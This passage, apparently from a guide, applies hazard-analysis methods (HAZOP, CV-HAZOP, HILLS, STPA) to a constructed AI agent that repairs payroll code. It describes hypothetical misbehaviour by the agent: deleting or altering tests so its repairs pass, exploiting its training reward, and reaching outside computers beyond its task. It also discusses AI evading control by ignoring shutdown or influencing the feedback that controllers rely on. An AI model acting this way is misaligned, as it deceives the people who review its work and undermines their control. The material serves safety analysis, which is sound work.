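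The method also identifies the same hazard many times. A fall caused by the robot came up 51 times in the use cases and 37 times in the messages, and someone had to recognise these as one hazard. Guiochet considers this the main limit of the method, since an expert has to decide how broadly to describe a hazard. The diagrams also leave out the robot's surroundings. A robot that works well in daylight may fail in a dim corridor, and analysing the conditions and messages would not reveal that.

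### CV-HAZOP: a checklist of difficult images

Many of a camera-based system's problems come from its surroundings. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision in general, meaning any program that extracts information from images. They wanted a checklist of difficult situations that others could use to judge whether their own test images were good enough.

Their nodes follow the path of light. It leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, bounces off objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm then processes the image. The team divided this path into seven locations and gave them 52 properties in total. The medium, for example, has transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

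The seven basic guidewords were not enough, so the team added ten for space and time. For example, "spatial periodic" suggests a lamp that projects a repeating pattern, and "temporal periodic" suggests a light that flickers 50 times a second. The 17 guidewords produced 884 combinations. At least three people examined each location separately and then compared results. They called a combination meaningless only if none of them could find a meaning for it. Some combinations could have several meanings, so the final checklist had 947 entries.

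According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, this took nine experts a year. They could justify the effort because the checklist is public and applies to many systems, but that breadth also means a user has to discard many of its entries. When six experts went through the entries for stereo vision, in which a program estimates distances from two cameras, they rejected 552 as irrelevant and couldn't judge another 106 from the images alone, which left 289.

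The experts then looked for those 289 in three well-known sets of test images, KITTI (road scenes) and two editions of Middlebury (indoor scenes). They found many examples of overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture, and objects hidden behind others. All three sets lacked many effects caused by interacting light sources, the medium or the camera's sensor. A program could therefore score well on all three without anyone knowing how it copes with the missing effects.

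To check whether the entries describe real difficulties, the team marked the places in the images where a listed problem occurred and ran six stereo programs on the images. The programs made errors more often in the marked areas than in the images as a whole, but about as often in randomly placed patches of the same size as in the whole images. For one of the six programs, the difference between the marked areas and the whole images was not statistically significant. Results for the road scenes were erratic, partly because reflections and dark materials had also caused errors in the laser scanner measurements used as the correct distances.

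All six programs used hand-written rules, so the results are better evidence about images than about learned networks, which may fail on images that look easy to a person. Zendel (2017) repeated the exercise in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* with five sets of images and nine programs. Images with listed problems again tended to be the difficult ones, and the paper lists test cases that were still missing. By the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries.

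The missing entries may be the most useful result for a team studying an AI system. If a row describes a plausible deviation that no test covers, it already outlines a new test.

### HILLS: three levels of a learning system

Zendel and colleagues treat the whole algorithm as one location. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues also apply guidewords to how a model is made and to its internal structure. Their method, HILLS, uses a separate HAZOP at each of three levels. The system level covers hardware, users and data connections. The lifecycle level covers the steps in building and deploying the model, such as collecting and labelling data. The inner level covers the model's layers, one by one or, in a large model, in blocks.

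Qi and colleagues examined an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it. Its camera sends pictures to YOLO, a neural network that detects and locates objects, and the vehicle uses the result to plan its path. They divided the system into eleven nodes: three at the system level, six at the lifecycle level and two at the inner level.

At the system level, the guideword "no" led to the deviation "no action". If the camera sends no data, the vehicle does nothing and the current pushes it off course. The suggested remedies are ordinary engineering measures, such as a second guidance system that uses sound and a monitor that detects blank images from the camera.

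The lifecycle level adds causes that a team looking only at the vehicle would miss. For example, wrongly labelled training pictures make the detector less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a *latent hazard*, because a bad label can't damage anything until the vehicle acts on the detector's output. They also gave some guidewords new meanings. For example, "part of" can refer to an incomplete definition. The guidewords they added include "wrong", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

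The inner level is less convincing. One of its nodes is "feature extracting", with the deviations "imprecise extracting" and "wrong extracting". The causes include too few layers and unsuitable settings, and the remedies are to add layers or choose better settings, all of which a machine learning engineer would already know. The analysis probably finds nothing new here because nobody can state the design intent of a block of layers precisely enough for a guideword to suggest anything specific.

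Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so a team can stop once it has found and mitigated all the hazards there. This saves work, but a team never knows whether it has found them all.

Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing guidewords is subjective, and that two experts may use different words for the same cause. HILLS links the levels partly by matching guidewords, for example by asking whether "no localisation" at one level explains "no action" at another. This matching works only if the experts chose the same or similar words. Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of one event depends on others. Experts would have to supply a table of probabilities for each dependent event, and the numbers in the paper's example are illustrative. They describe using such networks in practice as an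 open problem.

The lifecycle level is the part worth copying for the payroll company. The company's study covers the agent in use, but if the team adds training to the scope, it can apply the same guidewords to the reward and the practice tasks.

### Choosing nodes and properties for the bug-fixing agent

The rest of this example is constructed, like the agent itself. No company has run this study.

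The agent has seven parts, but most problems are likely to come from what passes between them. The team therefore groups the parts into five flows and adapts the design intents it wrote for the what-if session.

| Node | Design intent |
|---|---|
| Ticket, to the model | Describe one fault and supply a test that fails because of it |
| Commands, from the model to the workspace | Remove the fault and leave the rest of the program as it was |
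| Test results, back to the model | Give the current result of every test |
| Notes, from one ticket to the next | Carry useful facts |
| Code change, to the reviewer and then into the live program | Add a finished repair to the current program |

Grouping saves time, but the orchestrator no longer has rows of its own. If it fails to delete old workspaces, for example, the team may not notice.

"Helpfulness" is a poor choice of property because each team member would take "more helpfulness" to mean a different deviation. A more helpful agent might finish sooner, explain its work at greater length, or make improvements that nobody asked for. Some of the team would say that more helpfulness is not a problem at all. "Honesty" and "quality" are ambiguous in the same way.

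One remedy is to choose properties that someone could count or time. Another, which follows from how Guiochet treats conditions, is to replace "helpful" with a statement that is either true or false, such as "every employee affected by the fault now gets the right pay", and apply only the guidewords "no", "part of" and "other than". Both remedies can miss some failures. For example, an agent can meet every condition on the list and still leave behind a program that no engineer can understand.

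The team settles on three properties:

- *Content* is what the flow says or does.
- *Reach* is how many files, tests, tickets or people it affects.
- *Timing* is when it happens.

Reach is worth including because a model that can write any command can affect things far from the fault. A team studying a medical chatbot, whose output is advice, would probably drop reach and might use the dose or the patient's age instead.

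The team uses eight guidewords, the seven basic ones and "late". Applying them to three properties at each of five nodes gives 120 candidate deviations. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes ten hours, or two days of meetings if the team keeps to the six hours a day that Crawley recommends. With seven people present, that is 70 hours of staff time.

A fourth property would add 40 rows. Using all seven parts, five properties and all eleven guidewords would make 385 rows, or about 32 hours. Leaving out "early", "before" and "after" saves the team 45 rows, but then no guideword will prompt the team to ask what happens if the reviewer approves a change before the tests have finished.

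### Eight rows from the worksheet

L1 to L4 are the losses that the company named earlier: wrong pay, leaked personal data, lost records or code, and engineers' wasted time.

| | Node and property | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket, reach | Less | The ticket describes one employee, but the fault affects thousands | The customer noticed only one wrong payslip | The model repairs that case and the others stay wrong (L1) | Reviewer | Find out how many employees a fault affects before closing the ticket |
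| 2 | Ticket, timing | Reverse | Meaningless: a single arrival has no opposite | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | Commands, content | As well as | The model repairs the fault and also installs a package from the internet | The repair needs code that the workspace lacks | The package sends customer records to its maker (L2) | None; the reviewer does not see the commands | Ensure that only approved packages can enter the workspace |
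| 4 | Commands, reach | No | The commands change no files | An engineer has already repaired the fault | The agent wastes up to two hours (L4) | The reviewer sees an empty change | None |
| 5 | Test results, reach | Part of | The results cover only some of the tests | The model runs a selection to save time | An error elsewhere in the program goes unreported (L1) | Reviewer, if the change is small | Run every test before review |
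| 6 | Notes, content | As well as | The notes contain useful facts and also employees' names and pay | The model copies an example from the test database | The data remain after the company deletes the workspace (L2) | None | Keep personal data out of anything that outlasts the workspace |
| 7 | Code change, reach | More | The change alters forty files | Many parts of the program share the faulty code | The reviewer overlooks an error (L1) | Test results | Ensure that large changes get a longer review |
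| 8 | Code change, timing | Late | The change goes live a week after the model wrote it | The reviewer has a backlog | The old code replaces a tax update made during the week (L1) | None | Test each repair again on the current program before release |

The recorder keeps row 2 to show that the team did not skip it. The team should not give up on such rows too quickly, because an odd pairing sometimes makes people think of something new. Zendel and colleagues called a combination meaningless only after several people had failed to find a meaning for it.

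Row 6 is the unexpected finding. In the what-if session, the team worried that the notes might contain a mistake. Nobody thought of the notes file as a place where the company stores personal data, because the file's purpose is to help the model with the code. The guideword "as well as" prompts the team to ask what else the file could contain, and the security engineer remembers that the test database is a copy of real customer records. The notes are kept after the temporary workspace is gone, so any customer data in them would be kept too. Because the example is constructed, it shows how a guideword can lead to a finding, but not how often this happens.

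The team also finds the deleted test when they apply the guideword "other than" to the content of the commands, because they wrote the design intent as removing the fault rather than making the tests pass.

Most of the other 112 rows would probably be of little interest. Several will repeat each other because "less" and "part of" often lead to the same deviation. The team will need a way to decide which of the rest deserve further work.

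### When two things go wrong together

Rows 5 and 7 look acceptable when read separately, but each relies on a safeguard that the other removes. If the model runs only some of the tests, the reviewer can still spot an error in a small change. If the change is large and the reviewer misses an error, the tests should catch it. When the model makes a large change and runs only some of the tests, the reviewer and the tests can both miss the same error.

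A HAZOP team considers one deviation at a time and usually assumes that the rest of the system is working, so it can easily miss hazards that arise only when two deviations occur together. The team can't check every pair either, because 120 deviations form 7,140 pairs, which would take 595 hours at five minutes each.

The team can save time by pairing only the rows that rely on each other's nodes as safeguards. The leader can find most of these pairs by reading down the safeguard column, perhaps in an hour. The team will still miss pairs whose connection doesn't appear in that column, such as two flows that both slow down when the same computer is busy.

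Analysts can also follow the HAZOP with a fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine the two methods to turn a safety target for a whole system, such as an underwater vehicle, into reliability requirements for its machine learning parts.

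In a fault tree for the payroll company, "an error reaches the live program" would require a faulty change, an incomplete test run and a reviewer who misses the error. To calculate its probability, the company would need the probability of each. Suppose the model skips tests on one ticket in 20 and the reviewer misses an error in one faulty change in 50. If these were independent, both would happen for one faulty change in 1,000. They are probably not independent, because large changes take longer to test, which makes the model more likely to skip tests, and are harder to review. The true figure could be several times higher, and the company would have to watch the agent at work to find out.

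Pairing rows and drawing fault trees both start from things that have gone wrong. They are less useful when the model follows its instructions, the test runner reports results correctly, and the reviewer approves a change because the tests passed. The program can still be wrong if the reviewer takes those results as proof of something the tests never checked.

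## STPA: analysing an AI agent as part of a control loop

Analysts use STPA to look for accidents in which nothing has failed, such as when a wrong program passes both its tests and its review. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the coast of Washington state, where rental cars once could not leave the ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The cars, the devices and the ferries all worked, but the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

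In STPA, safety depends on constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and on controllers that enforce them. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to something and receives feedback on their effects. Poor feedback can cause problems even when the commands and equipment are sound. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the real aircraft had the same pedals. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Reproducing the dip would solve the problem, which stronger pedals would only have hidden.

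The analysis has four steps. The team names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one.

### Losses and hazards

The payroll company keeps the four losses from its what-if session: wrong pay (L1), leaked personal data (L2), lost records or code (L3) and engineers' wasted time (L4). It then states a hazard for each:

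- H1: the live program contains code that calculates pay wrongly (L1).
- H2: outsiders can reach personal data (L2).
- H3: unchecked commands can change live records or the main copy of the code (L3).
- H4: the live program contains changes that engineers cannot follow (L4).

These hazards are defined without reference to the model, so the list would still hold if people did all the repairs. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the live program must not contain code that calculates pay wrongly".

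Whenever a ticket arrives, the company is already in state H1 because a customer has found a fault, so doing nothing is also unsafe. If a reviewer holds back a good repair, people continue to be paid the wrong amount.

### The control structure

Next the team draws a diagram of who or what directs what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The deployed bug-fixing agent has three controllers.

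| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The live program | Approve or reject a change | The change, its test results and, later, customers' complaints |
| Orchestrator | The model's session | Start or end the session | The time, and the model's report that it has finished |
| Model | The workspace and the review queue | Edit a file, connect to another computer, submit a change | The output of its commands, including test results |

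The model's report that it has finished was hard to classify. The team lists it both as feedback and as a command, "submit the change", because the orchestrator acts on it by closing the session and passing the change to the reviewer. Rismani and colleagues met a similar question with a hospital warning system. An alarm is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software constrains them and belongs above them in the diagram.

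Every controller also has a *process model*, which is what it assumes about the thing it controls. The team can ask the reviewer what a passing test means to them and can read the orchestrator's code, but it can only infer the AI model's process model from its behaviour.

### Twenty places to look for an unsafe command

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in some context. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives its exact form with an example from a car: "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving [H-1]". The sentence has five parts:

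- the source, which is the controller (the computer);
- the type, which is the way the command is unsafe (the computer provides it);
- the control action (shift to park);
- the context (while the vehicle is moving);
- the link to a hazard (H-1).

The context matters most, because shifting to park is harmless in a stationary car. An analyst who writes only "computer shifts to park wrongly" has not said when the command is dangerous, so nobody can write a requirement to prevent it.

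A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller can fail to give a command that the situation needs, give one that causes a hazard, give an otherwise safe command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue a command for too long or too short a time. Duration matters only for continuous actions, such as braking.

The payroll company chooses five control actions, so the table below has 20 cells, four for each action. Each row shows the source and action, each column shows the type, and each cell shows the context and hazard.

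| | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model edits a file | when a second file contains the same fault [H1] | when the file is a test and the program still contains the fault [H1] | after its last test run [H1] | long after the fault has gone [H4] |
| Model connects to another computer | when the tax table in the workspace is out of date [H1] | when that computer holds the live pay records [H3] | after it has opened customer records [H2] | beyond the download that it needed [H2] |
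| Model submits the change | No hazard found: the session ends after two hours anyway | while the program still contains the fault [H1] | before the last test results arrive [H1] | Does not apply |
| Orchestrator ends the session | when the model is sending customer records out [H2] | when the model has edited only some of the files that need it [H1] | too late for a review before payday [H1] | Does not apply |
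| Reviewer approves the change | when the change would correct wrong pay [H1] | when this change and another approved that day would together make pay wrong [H1] | before the full test run has finished [H1] | Does not apply |

The middle cell of the third row, written out in full, is "The model submits the change while the program still contains the fault [H1]".

The table has 16 unsafe control actions, some of which would be hard to find by starting from a list of faults. For example, the orchestrator runs every command, so it handles the evidence that the model is sending records out. But its code checks only the clock and the model's report, so it lets the session continue. This can happen without any component failing, because the company never made any controller responsible for stopping a leak.

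The choice of rows limits what the team can find. The HAZOP study found personal data in the notes file, which this table would miss because "write a note" is not among the five actions. Broad actions can also hide dangerous commands, since "edit a file" covers both correcting a line and deleting a test. A team with time to spare should probably split the model's actions into narrower ones before adding more actions for the people.

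### The gap that Thomas wanted to close

Each unsafe control action needs a *loss scenario*, an explanation of how it could happen. In older versions of STPA, analysts developed these scenarios by examining a diagram of the control loop annotated with possible causes, such as delayed feedback, a faulty sensor or a conflicting command. Thomas quotes a complaint that this "feels ad-hoc" compared with the strict format for unsafe control actions. New analysts could get stuck, experienced ones repeated themselves, and reviewers had little to check a finished list of scenarios against.

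Thomas's newer method starts with a few broad scenarios and adds detail later:

1. Write the high-level scenarios, using a fixed form for each.
2. Look for solutions at that level.
3. Refine the scenarios with more detail about the design.
4. Look for solutions to the refined scenarios.

Looking for solutions early can save work. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) has analysts refine a scenario only if they have not yet found a solution. For example, if the orchestrator blocks every outside connection, the team need not work out the many reasons the model might open one.

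The fixed forms come from cutting the control loop into four stretches. For a command that is unsafe when given, they are as follows.

| Where the problem lies | General form | "Model submits the change while the fault remains" |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Feedback correctly shows the context, but the controller gives the command anyway | The results show a failing test, but the model submits the change |
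| Feedback | The context is true, but the feedback does not show it | The fault remains, but the results show no failure |
| Path of the command | The controller does not give the command, but the controlled process receives it | The model does not submit the change, but the review queue receives it |
| Controlled process | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The queue receives no submission, but lists the change as ready |

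The last two rows cover cases where the controller did the right thing. Teams easily forget them, because after writing "the model submits the change" they naturally ask what is wrong with the model. The other three types of unsafe action have their own versions of the four forms. For example, when a needed command is missing, the path-of-the-command form is that the controller gives the command but the process never receives it.

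For every form, Thomas asks for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. The Mars Polar Lander shows how an analyst can find causes that don't involve a failure. Suppose the lander is in the air and its sensor is working as specified, but the feedback indicates touchdown. The sensor signals touchdown whenever vibration exceeds a set level, so the vibration must have exceeded it. The analyst can now ask the engineers a narrow question: what could shake the footpads that hard in mid-air? Thomas's answers include the unfolding of the legs, which is what happened, and the forces from the parachute opening.

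Thomas lists 14 projects since 2016 that used the method, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars and software, and reports that in every project it identified critical scenarios that others had overlooked. This is the developer's own account and gives no counts. Thomas also concedes that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

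### Tracing a change that the model should not have submitted

The payroll company can work through the four forms for the submitted change.

The analysis of the feedback form is much the same as for the lander. One cause is a failure in which the test runner crashes and lists nothing. To find the others, the team assumes that the test runner works as specified. It runs the tests that it finds in the workspace, so it will list no failures whenever the workspace contains no failing test. The team then looks for ways this could happen while the program still has the fault. The model may have deleted the test or changed its expected answer. Or the test may check only one employee's pay when the fault also affects other employees in a different way.

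This reasoning leads to the deleted test even if nobody on the team has heard of an agent that deletes tests. But it requires an exact description of what the test runner does. A team that had written "runs all the tests" would have concluded that a missing failure means a crash. The example was also constructed by someone who already knew the answer.

The path-of-the-command form reveals a problem that the team missed in both earlier studies. After two hours the orchestrator ends the session, and the change goes to the reviewer whether or not the model has submitted it. The reviewer therefore can't tell a half-finished repair from a finished one. This is easy to fix, since the orchestrator can mark the change as unfinished or discard it. Similarly, the controlled-process form would lead the team to check how the queue decides that a change is ready. If the queue lists any workspace in which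 all the tests pass, it may offer the reviewer a change that the model is still editing.

The controller form is the hardest to refine. Here the model has a correct result showing that a test fails, but it submits the change anyway. Thomas suggests looking for explanations in the controller's responsibilities, its way of deciding, its process model, its interpretation of inputs, its internal state, and any other inputs that conflict with the correct one. In one project, experts on the system supplied such explanations in under 15 minutes. An engineer can go through the list for the orchestrator, whose code has a line for each decision. For the model, the team can only list possible explanations. The model may interpret the failure as an error in the test. Training may also have given it no incentive to withhold the change, since an unrepaired program earned a reward of 0 whether the model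 submitted it or ran out of time. That explanation concerns the training process, which a team can draw as a separate control structure. Within the present boundary, the company can give the model tasks that nobody could complete in two hours and count how often it submits a change anyway.

### Two correct repairs and a wrong payslip

The reviewer's approval leads to a loss in which every component does what the company built it to do.

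On the same morning, two customers report that the program does not deduct tax from bonuses. They describe the problem differently, and two engineers write separate tickets. In one session, the model adds the deduction to the file that calculates bonuses, and in the other it adds the deduction to the file that prepares payslips. Either repair is correct on its own.

The test runner runs every test in each workspace, and all pass. Two reviewers read the changes carefully, find them short and clear, and approve them. The changes affect different files, so the release program combines them without difficulty, and the next morning the live program taxes every bonus twice.

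In Thomas's scheme, this is a feedback problem. Each reviewer sees accurate test results for a program that will never go live, because the live program will contain both changes. Their process model is "the tests passed, so tomorrow's program is right", and nothing they receive contradicts it. Each ticket's test would fail on the combined program, but no one runs it there.

Testing each repair again on the current program before release, which was one of the HAZOP actions, would not have helped, because each repair passes when the other is absent. The company has to combine all the changes approved that day, run every test on the result and send the outcome to someone who can stop the release. Thomas would call this a structural solution, because it adds feedback that the control structure lacked. A behavioural solution changes what an existing controller must do, for example by requiring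 engineers to search for duplicate tickets. Such a search is worth doing but less dependable, because the two customers used different words.

The team could have found the same scenario in a HAZOP by pairing rows, if somebody had thought to pair one code change with another. STPA is more direct, because the analyst asks what the person who gives this command needs to know and who tells them.

### Adapting the method to AI

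Rismani and colleagues developed the PHASE guideline from three case studies. The first was a Dutch linear regression model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop. The third was artists' use of text-to-image tools to draw storyboards for videos. The team learned about the sepsis model from one meeting and a published paper, about the insulin system from monthly meetings with two researchers, and about the image tools from eight interviews and a 15-person workshop. The lead author then carried out STPA on each case and drew three control diagrams for each, one per boundary.

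The four steps needed little change. Apart from the losses and boundaries described earlier, the main adaptation was to sort unsafe control actions into three kinds:

- A controller malfunctions, as when the insulin pump does not release enough insulin.
- People make a poor design decision or misuse the system. For instance, the data team may train the sepsis model on variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, although its purpose is to give a warning before doctors suspect anything.
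- People fail to communicate, as when the developers of an image tool receive the wrong safety requirements, or receive them too close to the launch.

A common cause across the cases was a missing feedback loop between teams. Developers of image tools often train on pictures that another group collected earlier, and that group does not find out how the pictures affected the model. An analyst who examined the data and the model separately could easily miss this problem.

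Rismani and colleagues, judging their own method, conclude that STPA applies readily to AI systems, and four graduate students tried out a draft of the guideline. This is reasonable evidence that people can carry out the analysis, but it does not show how many hazards the analysis missed, because nobody else examined the same systems independently. None of the three cases involved an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly. For example, no arrow in the diagram would suggest that the payroll company's reviewers approve a friend's tickets more quickly.

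Other research keeps the steps of STPA unchanged and gives analysts ideas to use in them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for the scenario step. Each row links a hazard and a control action to a possible cause and to the characteristic of AI behind it, such as deception or learning that continues after release. Readers can work from effect to cause for hazard analysis, or from cause to effect to design a remedy or a regulation.

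Several of the prompts concern human controllers, who may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because the business depends on it. They may also relax a safeguard after a period without incidents that was due more to luck than to safety. At the payroll company, for example, they might stop requiring reviews of small changes after six months without one. They may underestimate what the system can do because it performed below its ability when they tested it.

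Other prompts concern what the controller believes about the AI system's aims. They cover goal misgeneralization and rewards that differ slightly from the intended objective. An analyst with no background in machine learning would be unlikely to think of either from a general prompt such as "flawed process model".

Barrett and colleagues cover only systems in operation where people are the controllers and the AI is part of what they control. They leave out systems with several interacting AI agents, interactions between separate systems that contain AI, systems that improve themselves or modify their own training, and systems in which an AI is the controller. Their prompts therefore fit the reviewer's part of the payroll diagram better than the model's, since the model controls the workspace.

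Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in private chats. Human overseers check samples of the messages the agent flags and of those it does not. In one scenario, an overseer adds a single keyword to the agent's instructions and the agent's overall accuracy falls, because nobody can predict how the change will interact with what it has learned. They found the table straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. This is encouraging, but they wrote both the table and the case. They also mention Mylius (2025), who applied STPA to a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for an AI agent doing research inside a company, and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

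### Turning hazards into rules that a program can enforce

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted form of STPA to derive rules that another program could enforce. This matters because a list of scenarios is of little use if the only remedy is to instruct the model to avoid them. The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

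In the paper's main example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, telling them the reason. This happens even though each tool works, no one attacks the system, and the user approved moving the meeting.

To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues first list everyone the agent affects, including the other people at the meeting. They write down what each person values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues value prompt news, so the loss is a late message. From the behaviour that could cause each loss, they derive a requirement, and then restate it precisely enough for a computer to check:

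- Emails must leave out private information. As a rule on data flows, an event's details are private to anyone not attending it, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain anything that is private to its recipient.
- Attendees must hear about changes promptly. As a rule on the order of tools, one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

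A program outside the agent would compare each tool call with the rules before running it. It could block the call, require a further call, allow the call, or ask the user. It would ask only in doubtful cases, because people who constantly receive requests for confirmation stop reading them.

Doshi and colleagues checked the rules by describing the tools and messages in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. Useful sequences, such as moving a meeting and telling everyone, were still possible under the rules.

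The result is a guarantee about a model of the system, up to the chosen length. The program that would enforce the rules in a real agent had not yet been built. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the medical appointment is marked as public in the calendar, the rules permit the leak. Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply the labels, which could work within one company but requires a way to establish trust when the tools come from unknown providers. Their short paper has no control diagram or table of unsafe control actions, so it is better evidence for the step from requirement to rule than for STPA's way of finding hazards.

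The payroll company could treat one of its cells in the same way. "The model connects to another computer after it has opened customer records [H2]" would become a rule that blocks all outside connections for the rest of the session once a command has read the test database. The model could still download what it needs before it reads the database.

Enforcement would be harder than for the calendar agent, though. The calendar agent has three tools with known effects, and the enforcing program can tell them apart by name. The bug-fixing agent has in effect one tool, which runs whatever text the model writes, and a command that opens a connection can be written in many ways. The company would do better to block the connection at the edge of the workspace than to inspect the text. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a narrow task because nobody can state precise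 requirements for an agent that might do anything.

### If nobody can control the system

Every downward arrow in a control structure implies that the controller can constrain what lies below it. This is a fair assumption for a pump, but a highly capable AI system might ignore a command, predict it and act first, or influence the feedback the controller relies on. The diagram would then show control that does not exist, and an analysis based on it could make a dangerous system look well supervised.

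Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that if advanced AI cannot be controlled, in theory or in practice, no one could build an effective control structure, and it is unclear what modelling one would achieve. They reply that trying to model one can still help designers understand that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. Rismani and colleagues similarly expect control structure diagrams to be useful for finding where people and technical systems lack control.

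A weaker controller directing something more capable has some precedent in STPA. Barrett and colleagues point out that analysts have applied the method to companies, where one chief executive directs an organisation that knows and can do far more than any individual. They add that AI systems may differ from companies in speed, in how hard they pursue an objective and in how widely they can deceive. The speed difference alone could make human control fail, because feedback would arrive too late and the controller would have to act on predictions.

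The reply works only if the team notices that its control structure is ineffective. A team can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" even if the command would not work, so it has to ask what carries out the command if the model does not cooperate, and whether the model can alter the feedback.

Some of the controls and feedback around the bug-fixing agent depend on the model's own behaviour. The two-hour limit holds whatever the model does, because the orchestrator stops running its commands. An instruction in the ticket to leave the tests alone works only if the model follows it. The model can edit the tests, so it partly controls the test results that reach the reviewer. The company can correct this by keeping a second copy of the tests outside the workspace and running that copy before release.

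The team could answer both questions wrongly for a much more capable system. They might believe a workspace is sealed because none of them can think of a way out. So if they can't draw an effective control structure, that is strong evidence against building the system, but being able to draw one is much weaker evidence for building it.

Barrett and colleagues' reply to the objection also depends on someone acting on the failure. The team must be free to conclude "do not build this", and the company must listen. But Barrett and colleagues say that their framework takes the existence of more capable systems as given and is not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy them.

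## Finding reward exploitation and goal misgeneralization in the training process

The payroll company's three studies examined the bug-fixing agent in use, but some of their findings suggested causes in its training. For example, the agent may submit an unrepaired program because doing so never reduced its reward. To follow up, the team can redraw the study's boundary around the training run and apply the same prompts. The best time to do this is before training starts, when the developers can still easily change the reward and the practice tasks.

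### Training as a control structure

Training consists of commands and feedback, so a team can draw it as an STPA diagram. For the bug-fixing agent, the diagram has three controllers.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The training run | Choose the practice tasks, write the reward program, stop training, release the model | Average scores, and the few sessions that they read |
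| Training algorithm | The policy | Make an action more or less probable | The score of each session |
| Policy | The practice workspace | Edit a file, run the tests, finish | The output of its commands |

The reward program is the sensor in this loop. Like the float switch in the oil tank, it measures one thing, and everything else depends on that measurement. In the training algorithm's process model, a session that scored 1 went well and a session that scored 0 went badly. The developers know more, but they mostly see averages, because nobody has time to read hundreds of thousands of sessions. The diagram includes no feedback that would let any controller check whether the fault is gone.

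The team also needs a hazard that fits this boundary, such as H5: the finished model tends to submit changes that leave the fault in place. One unsafe control action is "The training algorithm makes a behaviour more probable when that behaviour left the fault in place [H5]". In Thomas's scheme this is a feedback problem, because the score is 1 even though the fault remains. It can happen when the algorithm, the reward program and the model all work as specified.

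Rismani and colleagues drew a similar diagram for the design of their insulin system, with the developer as the main controller and a doctor giving advice. The unsafe control actions arose when the developer specified the reward, built the simulated patients, chose the model's inputs, tuned the training settings or decided when to evaluate. One loss scenario was a reward that favours quick drops in blood sugar over the patient's long-term health. When they analysed the pump in use, the corresponding entry was only "improper design of the reward function". Analysing the design stage gave a more specific finding, which a developer could act on.

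In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues look for causes in the machine learning model as well as in hardware and software. One cause they list is a sparse reward, meaning that the agent rarely receives feedback during training. They suggest reward shaping, which adds reward signals to guide the agent. This may well help it learn, but the agent might also earn each added reward without doing the task, so the analysis team should examine these rewards as it would the original.

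### Applying "other than" to the reward

In a HAZOP of training, one node is the score that passes from the reward program to the training algorithm. When the team applies the guideword "other than" to this node, the resulting deviation depends on which design intent they have recorded.

| Recorded design intent | Deviation | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Give 1 when all the tests pass | The program gives 1 for something other than passing tests | A crash that looks like a pass, or a miscounted result |
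| Give 1 when the fault is gone and the rest of the program works as before | The program gives 1 for something other than a repair | Deleted tests, altered tests, answers copied into the program |

With the first intent, deleting a test again doesn't count as a deviation, so the prompt can reveal only faults in the reward program. Choosing this intent is an easy mistake because "all the tests pass" is what the developers wrote in the code and probably also how they describe the task to each other.

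The prompt therefore works only if the team has already described the intended outcome without mentioning the score. The team also needs an exact description of what the reward program reads and a list of what the agent can change. It can then look for ways the agent could produce the readings that earn reward without achieving the intended outcome. Besides altered tests and copied answers, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, lists exiting early with a code that signals success.

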